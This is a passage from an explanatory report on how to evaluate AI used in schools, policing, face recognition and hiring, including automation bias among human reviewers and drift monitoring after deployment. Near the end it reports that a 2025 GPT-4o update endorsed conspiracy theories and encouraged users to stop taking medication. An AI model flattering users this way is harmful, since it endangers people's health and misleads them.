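Government standards for school AI mostly concern safety. England's Department for Education first published its expectations for generative AI products in January 2025. They include filtering harmful content, monitoring use, and protecting security and privacy. A supplier can meet such requirements without a trial showing that pupils learn more.

The US Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 ranks evidence of effectiveness in four tiers, from a well-run randomised trial at the top to a well-reasoned case, backed by some effort to study the effects, at the bottom. A product can therefore qualify as "evidence-based" at the lowest tier before anyone has measured its effect on pupils.

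Most of the stronger evidence comes from trials that charities, research funders and vendors choose to pay for. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the Sierra Leone trial. Google led the overall research and Fab AI led the evaluation. The Tennessee trial had public and charitable research funding, and Khan Academy had no part in designing it. Few buyers commission such tests, but Maryland's provost commissioned one of the university's own product.

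Funders also pay for weaker studies as a first step. Accelerate commissioned one on Goblins, a maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all. The heavier users may have been keener on maths, so the study can't show that Goblins helped. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, an unusually high share, but only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week.

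Trials have concentrated on mathematics and related subjects, where a short test can measure progress. Much less is known about writing or history, or about how several years with an AI tutor affect a child's willingness to work alone. Products also change faster than researchers can publish trial results. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo just after the Tennessee trial ended, so a district buying it now gets a version the trial didn't test.

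Trial funders have focused more on tools that teach students than on tools that judge them. A district that buys marking software, or a university that buys a cheating detector, may have to test it themselves. They can do this cheaply because they already have years of marked work on file.

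## Policing: measuring effects when police activity creates the data

Police records show only the crimes that police learned about. Police usually learn of a burglary because the victim reports it, but they learn of drug dealing mostly by looking for it, so a street with more patrols will have more recorded drug offences even if no more dealing happens there. Software trained on these records may send officers back to places where they have already looked, and an evaluator who checks it against the same records may conclude that it works. A university testing a cheating detector can avoid this problem by using old essays that it knows students wrote.

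### The feedback loop

Suppose two areas, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the area with more records, and the patrol discovers one crime wherever it goes. North gets the patrol every day, so after 300 days it has 360 records and South still has 40. The software's choices seem correct because the patrol always finds a crime in North, but it would have found one in South too.

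The best-known mathematical model of this loop has a less extreme rule. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, sent one officer to two areas at random, in proportion to their records, so an area with 60% of the records gets 60% of the patrols on average. If *n* is an area's number of records and *λ* is the chance that a patrol there discovers a crime, the chance that the next new record comes from area 1 is

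*n*₁*λ*₁ ÷ (*n*₁*λ*₁ + *n*₂*λ*₂)

If both areas have equal crime but North starts with 60 records and the other area with 40, North's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, most likely between about 50% and 69%. The initial imbalance doesn't necessarily grow, but new records don't reliably correct it.

The area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference in crime rates, but this can take a very long time. For example, patrols might discover a crime on 11% of visits to one area and 10% of visits to the other. If both areas start with the same number of records and the software keeps them all, the total number of records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before the 11% area got 90% of patrols. Patrols concentrate in one area much faster when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland,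 California, in which each record had a 1% chance of expiring at every step. Within 1,000 days, one area was getting all the patrols, although it had only 57% of the two areas' drug use.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in whether or not police patrol the area. If reports count as much as patrol discoveries, the model's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that people report crime equally readily everywhere. In a simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less often.

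Ensign and colleagues propose a correction to the data that requires no change to the software. If one area gets 90% of patrols and another gets 10%, the force discards 90% of the records of crimes that patrols discover in the first area and 10% in the second. Areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the data, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The force could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from areas that officers patrol more often. In simulations of PredPol, then the best-known commercial product, the corrected patrol shares fluctuated around the right values.

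Neither version helps if patrols never visit an area, as in the North and South example, so a force also has to send some patrols to places that the software ranks low. Both also assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. The mathematician George Mohler also proposed building a penalty for unequal treatment of demographic groups into the software, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

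Replacing the software with an ordinary map of recent crimes doesn't remove the problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared a PredPol-type model with simple maps of where recorded crime was densest, simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. All the methods concentrated patrols over time. The PredPol-type model detected the most crime under seven of the eight sets of conditions and usually had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what an earlier study of Oakland found. The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the true amount of crime, so it can't show whether those records were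 biased.

### Trials of predictive patrol maps

Simulations can show where patrols would go, but not whether they would reduce crime. The main randomised trials, run between 2011 and 2016, tested software that vendors have since replaced or renamed. The evaluators mostly counted burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report, so extra patrols were unlikely to inflate the figures much.

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues randomised days instead of places in Los Angeles. For every shift, an algorithm and a crime analyst each marked twenty 150-metre squares on a map. A random draw decided which map officers would get for the next 24 hours, and the officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The trial covered 510 days of policing across three divisions. In one division, the researchers compared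 accuracy without the influence of patrols by checking each map on days when officers were using the other map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%.

The trial is better known for a 7.4% reduction in crime, which the researchers estimated by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers had spent in the marked squares, not by comparing the two sets of days. On algorithm days, they found about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes. The trial did not randomise those minutes. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on quiet days, so low crime could have caused the extra patrols. A direct comparison shows little difference. In the Foothill division, the published counts are 346 crimes for 62 algorithm days and 347 for 62 analyst days. Several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, according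 to R Street Institute's *What works in American policing part 6*.

A later analysis of the Los Angeles trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. This is only weak evidence that the algorithm was unbiased, because the analysts also worked from police records, and both kinds of map could have had the same bias.

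In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five to compare predictive patrols with ordinary policing. In one group, officers were told at the start of their shift which blocks the HunchLab software had picked. Two other groups also sent a dedicated car to those blocks, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group policed as usual. Over three months, marked cars were associated with 31% less property crime in and around the chosen blocks, but the interval around that estimate ran from a 73% fall to a 77% rise.

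The result was so uncertain because few crimes happen in a handful of blocks during one shift. The five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in the areas the software picked, or about 14 each, so a 31% fall means roughly four fewer crimes per district. The researchers also checked whether crime moved to the following eight hours. They found about 40% less crime in that period, though this too could have been chance. They found no benefit for violent crime from either marked or unmarked cars. Even a clear fall in crime wouldn't have shown that the software was useful, because no group sent the same cars to blocks chosen from an ordinary crime map.

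The research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime from a model built by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 articles, of which only six met the strongest standard of evidence, according to the R Street Institute. Reviews and simulations seem to have appeared since then, but no new large trial. Speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) were still asking for randomised trials.

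Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Chicago had already abandoned a list that scored residents on their risk of being involved in a shooting. RAND found that people on an early version of that list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. An evaluator who used arrests to check the scores could have mistaken the effect of police attention for accurate prediction.

Police still use predictive maps, mostly as part of larger products. The American company SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab in 2018 and later took over the customers of PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica. Some forces use risk terrain modelling, an open method that maps features such as bus stops and vacant buildings. The R Street Institute reports that crime fell in several cities that combined this method with action tailored to each place, but, as in Philadelphia, the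 results don't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the response.

### Gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's best-known product, is designed to detect gunfire. Microphones on roofs and lampposts pick up a bang, software calculates its location from when the sound reached each microphone, and company staff review the recording before alerting police.

Chicago's inspector general audited the system in 2021 by matching 50,176 alerts to police records. Officers documented evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of the alerts (9%). New York City's comptroller published a similar audit in 2024. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded and couldn't confirm the other 771.

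An unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, because a gunman can leave before police arrive, and not every gun drops cartridge cases. The true share of New York's alerts that were gunfire could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. The audits tell us more about the use of officers' time than about accuracy, since police answered nearly eight alerts for every shooting they confirmed. To measure accuracy, a tester would have to fire guns at known times and places and set off fireworks at others. This test would also show how many shots the system misses.

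Gunshot-detection microphones also create a feedback problem. In Chicago they covered 12 of the 22 police districts, so those districts had records of gunfire that the others lacked. The inspector general found that some officers had cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone.

Piza and colleagues (2024) studied how gunshot-detection microphones affected crime in Chicago and Kansas City by comparing areas that had them with weighted combinations of similar areas that did not. Police recovered more guns or ballistic evidence, but the researchers found no reduction in the number of people shot. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, while New York renewed its contract that December.

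### AI-drafted police reports

Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts reports from the camera's audio for officers to edit. Axon markets it mainly as a way to save time. Adams and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, the software did not significantly change how long officers spent writing. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided against buying it in 2025 after a three-month trial in which it saved little time. Both trials used early versions, and language models have improved a great deal since, so current versions may save more.

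Neither result shows whether the reports were accurate, which matters more to a defendant. An evaluator could show officers videos of staged incidents and randomly choose who gets an AI draft. Reviewers who don't know which reports used AI would then check them against the videos for omissions and false statements. Real reports are harder to check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so an auditor could not tell the software's mistakes from the officer's. These reports also become crime records, so a consistent error in the drafts could later affect where predictive software sends patrols.

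### The Croydon cameras

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) fixed live face recognition cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at two places on Croydon's high street, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. The Home Office cited the arrest and crime figures in November 2026 when it announced new laws on the technology.

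The arrests show that the cameras helped police find wanted people, some of them suspected of rape or kidnap, but not how many of them police would have found anyway, or how much sooner the cameras found them. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence of the cameras' effect, because it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests took about 100 hours of operation, or roughly 2% of the six months. For the cameras to have reduced crime by a tenth over the whole period, their effect must have lasted well beyond those hours. It could have, since people in custody can't commit crimes on the high street and others may have stayed away. But specialist officers and neighbourhood police were on the street during every operation, and their presence could have deterred crime without any cameras.

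The choice of place and year also complicates the comparison. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and an area chosen after an unusually bad period will often improve anyway. Police may also have used face recognition there in the earlier year. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reports 249 arrests from its use in the borough since the start of 2024, including those in the first three months of the pilot. The comparison may therefore be partly between fixed cameras and vans.

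A comparison area would show how far crime would probably have fallen anyway, and figures for nearby streets would show whether some crime had moved there. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 10.5% fall.

| | Crimes the year before | Crimes during the pilot | Expected without cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street with cameras | 1,000 | 895 | 930 | −35 |
| Surrounding streets | 500 | 480 | 465 | +15 |
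| Similar high street without cameras | 1,000 | 930 | | |

Crime fell by 7% on the comparison high street, so the evaluator expects the same fall in the other two places. The cameras then account for a drop of 35 crimes, rather than 105, on the high street where they were used, and 15 of those crimes may have moved around the corner. That leaves a net reduction of 20, which is too small to distinguish from chance with only one comparison area. A real evaluation would need several comparison areas with similar crime trends before the pilot. Nearby streets can also benefit from a police operation, and the reduction near the cameras would then understate the total effect.

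In January the Met said it would evaluate the pilot's effectiveness in the coming months. The results it released in May include no comparison area and no check for displacement, and the Home Office was still using the before-and-after figure six months later. No independent evaluation seems to have been published. Earlier trials also left the effect on crime unclear. *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild* (Yeung and Li, 2025) reviews live face recognition trials by European police between 2016 and 2020. Computer Weekly reported that one of the forces, South Wales Police, ran 69 deployments that it described as trials, and that the Cardiff University researchers who evaluated them couldn't quantify any effect on crime prevention.

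The Met has a chance to do better. It planned to bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by December 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. It could list suitable sites across London and randomly choose which get cameras first. Sending the same number of officers to the waiting sites would separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the officers. Randomising days at a single site, as in Los Angeles, would be cheaper but would miss part of the effect, because someone arrested on a camera day is also absent on the days that follow.

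### Outcomes beyond crime and arrests

| Outcome | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Crimes reported by victims, crime surveys, hospital treatment for assaults | Changes in crime that depend less on where officers look |
| The same figures for nearby streets and later hours | Crime that moved, or benefits that spread |
| Every stop, with its reason, length and result, by ethnic group | Stops that achieved nothing, and who bore them |
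| Charges and convictions | Arrests that came to nothing |
| Officer hours, and response times elsewhere | The cost of the operation, including work that officers left undone |
| Public trust, before and after, with and without the system | Loss of confidence or willingness to help police |

The Met reported one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by in Croydon. That figure counts mistakes by the software, but a stop can also be wrong when the match is right, for example if a court has already withdrawn the warrant. The Met deletes each watchlist straight after the operation. This protects privacy, but an auditor can't check the list for outdated entries later, so someone has to record them at the time.

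Some stops lead to no arrest even though the software and the watchlist are both correct. The Home Office reported that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing that justified an arrest. Police may consider such checks worthwhile, but an evaluation that counts only arrests leaves them out. In Croydon, the Met published how many arrests it made but not how many people officers stopped.

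Arrests per hour also don't account for the number of officers involved. If ten officers worked at each Croydon operation, one arrest every 35 minutes would mean almost six officer-hours per arrest. An evaluator could compare that with the time police normally take to find a wanted person. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who opposes the technology, complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met doesn't disclose the true cost of its deployments.

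Measures of public opinion depend heavily on what people are asked. The Met says that 85% of Londoners back its use of live face recognition to keep them safe, while Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports a poll in which most Londoners had concerns about it. Both can be true because people can support a technology and still worry about errors or privacy. The University of Reading asked the same survey questions in 2020 and 2026. Support for using face recognition in criminal investigations hardly changed, at 90% and 89%, but Policing Insight reports that the share who trusted police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

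National surveys can't show whether a particular deployment changed local opinion. An evaluator would have to survey residents of the camera area and a comparison area before and after the deployment, and interview people whom officers had stopped. The answers would also help interpret the crime figures, because if residents lose trust in the police and report fewer crimes, recorded crime falls even though just as many people are victims.

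## Measuring what human reviewers do with the output

After NPL found that the Cognitec software returned far more false matches for some groups than for others, officials said that people would catch the mistakes. According to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a British government document, police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. Employers and insurers often similarly say that a recruiter or a doctor makes the final decision.

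Reviewers may correct the software's errors, accept them, or overrule the software when it was right. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The strength of this bias varies with the task and the reviewer, so a deployer has to measure it among its own staff.

### High agreement can hide missed errors

Deployers sometimes report how often reviewers agree with the software, but that figure is not very informative on its own. Suppose software proposes a match in 1,000 face searches, and a tester knows that 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

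| | Match is right | Match is wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 940 | 45 | 985 |
| Reviewer rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agreed with the software 98.5% of the time, which could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Two other rates separate these possibilities:

wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%

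right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 10 ÷ 950 = about 1%

These reviewers have some skill, since rejecting 15 matches at random would catch fewer than one error on average. But their rejections spare only five innocent people from investigation and discard ten correct leads. That may be worthwhile if a false accusation does more than twice as much harm as a lost lead. Even so, the review gives much weaker protection than people would expect if told that "a person checks every match".

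The tester needs both rates, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The tester also needs many wrong outputs. With only 50, the true share of errors that reviewers catch could be from about 4% to 21%.

Automation bias explains only part of the 90%, because some lookalikes would fool the reviewers anyway. To measure its share, the tester can show some reviewers the same pairs of faces without mentioning that software proposed a match. If they wrongly accept 30% of the lookalikes, the software's suggestion accounts for the other 60 percentage points.

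Medical researchers have for years separated cases where the AI's suggestion was right from cases where it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose the right grade for 82% when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

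### What inspectors found in British face searches

A retrospective search in Britain has two human checks. An operator verifies the matches and then passes them to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine these safeguards, and the inspectorate reported on police forces and the National Crime Agency in November 2026.

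Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports weaknesses in the second check. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it. Others knew but didn't always do enough to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Some users had submitted pictures containing several faces, which makes the results less reliable before any reviewer sees them.

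"A small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches were wrong. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Neither figure shows how many possible matches were the right person or how many the operators rejected. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complained that police weren't logging their use of the searches, so inspectors working from records could have missed some cases.

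Operators' workload may grow, because in 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search relevant databases before closing any investigation, Biometric Update reported. The extra searches should identify more offenders. But if they are more often for people who aren't in the database, a larger share of the candidates will be wrong, and operators' ability to reject them will matter more.

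Kathryn Stone, the inspector who presented the findings, called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards and better governance. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly. The Information Commissioner's audits had already found that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras, and that training and records needed to improve, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. A national standard could require forces to record every operator's decision and whether the match later proved right. Forces could then fill in the two-by-two table for cases where other evidence settled who the person was.

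Even a perfect reviewer can't find a match that the software never returned. Computer Weekly reported that a Scottish review found a "sizeable portion" of custody pictures couldn't be searched, partly because a software fault had saved them at too small a size. An operator who sees no match because the picture was unsearchable has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Supervisors did not check some 8,700 of the roughly 26,000 face searches that New York police ran, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). A city watchdog's report of 17 November 2026 found gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. It includes a letter from public defenders about Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after a face search. Williams says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, a difference police could have checked in seconds. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices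 face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says he spent two days in custody before the case was dismissed.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people the lists of similar faces that software produces when it screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though highly trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Daily practice therefore seems a poor substitute for specialist training or selection, perhaps because officers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

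### Biased recommendations in hiring

A face recognition match is either right or wrong, but a recruiter may have to choose among several equally good applicants. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington studied this situation in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations in a total of 1,526 hiring scenarios.

In each scenario, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Two White men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was less qualified and served to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched rates the researchers had estimated from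 real models.

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe. They did this about equally whether the AI favoured White or non-White candidates, so they were mostly following the recommendations rather than a prejudice of their own. Some followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor or unimportant.

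The participants weren't professional recruiters and had no stake in who got the job. The candidates in each scenario were also equally good, so following the AI to break any single tie was harmless. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so an employer should calculate selection rates for both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' final choices. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, and recruiters then interview 48% of men and 31% of women, human review has narrowed the gap only from 20 points to 17.

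Recruiters can also err by overruling a good tool. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. If those managers had spotted strengths the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

### Four remedies

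Planting errors can both measure how often reviewers catch mistakes and help them catch more. A supervisor slips outputs known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work and intercepts any that they accept. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A police force could plant searches for volunteers who aren't in its database, and an employer could plant strong invented applicants with low scores. With 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

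The planted errors have to be rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with many errors would therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are in their ordinary work. Planting errors helps only partly as training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) taught 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated aid and exposed some of them to failures of the aid during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely.

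A second reviewer is useful only if the first hasn't influenced them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge pairs of faces labelled with an earlier decision. The labels shifted their judgements by about the same amount whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a person. A second reviewer should therefore see neither the software's score nor the first reviewer's verdict.

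If two reviewers each catch half of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. The gain is probably smaller with face searches, because the software picks out the most similar face among more than 16 million records, and a lookalike who fools one reviewer is likely to fool the next. Photo line-ups held after a match have the same problem, and witnesses have picked out the lookalike. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a phone's location, is a better second check. If either reviewer can veto a match and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, police could lose nearly 10% of them.

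Another option is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the recommendation and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants disliked the most effective designs most.

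Reviewers can agree with an AI less often without judging better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A deployer that counted only the AI errors caught would have overrated the benefit of answering first. Neither experiment tested requiring written reasons, for which there is less evidence. An officer can't judge a face match before seeing the candidate, but could record the suspect's height, build and tattoos beforehand and then be required to explain any conflict with the candidate's.

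A minimum review time rules out only the most obvious rubber-stamping. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to read a patient's file. But staff can satisfy a two-minute rule by leaving the file open, and someone who doesn't know what to look for may gain little from the extra minutes. Extra time is probably best spent on cases where the software is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that allowing more time for those cases, and explaining why, helped people overrule wrong advice.

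### Where human review helps

Reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds to doubt the score.

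Adding a human reviewer can also improve face comparison if the reviewer is an expert and judges independently. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested forensic examiners and software on 20 difficult pairs of faces. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's gave a median score of 1. The examiners hadn't seen the algorithm's answer, unlike a police operator who starts from a list that software has already ranked.

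Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A human check that reduces errors now may add them as the software improves, so deployers have to repeat the measurement.

Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm would have been, but the other 10% were more accurate and fairer. A deployer that measures each reviewer separately can find out what information the good ones use, and require a second opinion before the others override the software.

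## Monitoring systems after they are in use

A deployer's tests measure how its software and reviewers perform at the time. The software, the people and the setting can all change afterwards, and performance may change with them, which engineers call drift.

### Why a test expires

A vendor's update can suddenly change a system's results in ways that tests of the old version could not have predicted. In 2021 a new algorithm replaced the one used to search Britain's Police National Database. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Home Office tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but more false positives for women than for men.

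Deployers also change the settings. Police chiefs raised the threshold for that database and then lowered it again. For live cameras, Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that NPL recommends a threshold of 0.64, but some police systems use 0.6 and forces may lower the setting.

Performance can drift even if nobody changes the software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this happens. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, as when a new advertisement attracts more career changers to a job. In label shift, the base rate changes, as it did when AI-written admissions essays became common. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and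 outcomes changes. For example, a polished cover letter is much weaker evidence of a careful applicant now that a chatbot can write one.

A deployer can often detect a change in the cases or the base rate from records of inputs and scores. To detect concept drift, it also has to find out the right answers for recent cases, which takes time and money. Even in medicine this kind of monitoring is uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

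### A monitoring routine

1. Log every case, including those the system didn't flag. The log should hold the software version, the threshold, the score, the reviewer's decision and, once known, the outcome. It also needs each person's group, or enough information to estimate it.
2. Watch for sudden changes. Staff compare the share of cases flagged, and the mix of inputs, with the figures at launch. When the vendor issues an update, they run a fixed set of old cases through both versions before switching.
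3. Check a random sample. Staff draw cases by lot, including unflagged ones to find what the system misses, and someone who can't see the system's output works out the right answer.
4. Compare each group's error rate with its rate at launch, because an average can hide a decline in one group.
5. Decide in advance what result triggers a pause, and who can order it. In workshops that NIST held in 2025, participants said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

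Dolin and colleagues propose framing the last two steps as a statistical test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the error rates at launch and now, *n*₀ and *n*₁ for the numbers of cases checked, and *τ* for the tolerance, one version is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀ − *τ*) ÷ √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁]

If *z* is above 1.645, chance is an unlikely explanation at the 5% level.

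Suppose a school district tested its marking software at launch on 1,000 essays, 100 of them by second-language writers. The software got 8% of the marks wrong, both for second-language writers and for the other students. The district will tolerate a rise of two percentage points in the error rate. A term later, teachers re-mark 400 randomly chosen essays without seeing the software's marks.

| | Essays checked | Wrong marks | Error rate, with margin of error | *z* |
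|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 360 | 36 | 10% ± 3 | 0.0 |
| Second-language writers | 40 | 12 | 30% ± 14 | 2.6 |
| All | 400 | 48 | 12% ± 3 | 1.1 |

The overall error rate has risen by four points, but the sample is too small to show that the true rise exceeds two points. The district would keep using the software if it considered only the average. For second-language writers, the evidence is strong enough to stop using it, even though the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. Sampling 200 essays from each group would cut that margin of error from 14 points to about six, but the district would then have to weight the two groups by their real shares to calculate the overall rate.

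More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Requiring stronger evidence each month or confirming an alarm with a second sample would reduce false alarms, but either would leave a faulty system in use for longer.

Essex Police stopped using its cameras because of a study it had commissioned, not because routine monitoring had found a fault. During the pause, the force also examined the outcomes of earlier deployments and found no sign of disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. It has promised to keep reviewing alerts and outcomes, but these reviews can't detect the gap in recognition rates that the Cambridge researchers found, because they leave out everyone the cameras missed. The force doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up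 of its watchlists, so it can't tell whether a group triggers more alerts than expected from its share of the list.

### How complaints become evidence

Sampled checks find the kinds of error that a deployer thought to look for, whereas complaints can reveal others. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the posts drew attention to the fault because it was widespread and examples of it were popular. Posts about a less striking fault that affects a small group won't spread as widely. They propose permanent systems that collect reports about one product, pool them, and act when a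 pattern emerges. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Pooled reports are hard to interpret, because a group may file more of them simply because it has more members or complains more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for this problem. It uses the ratio

over-representation = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users

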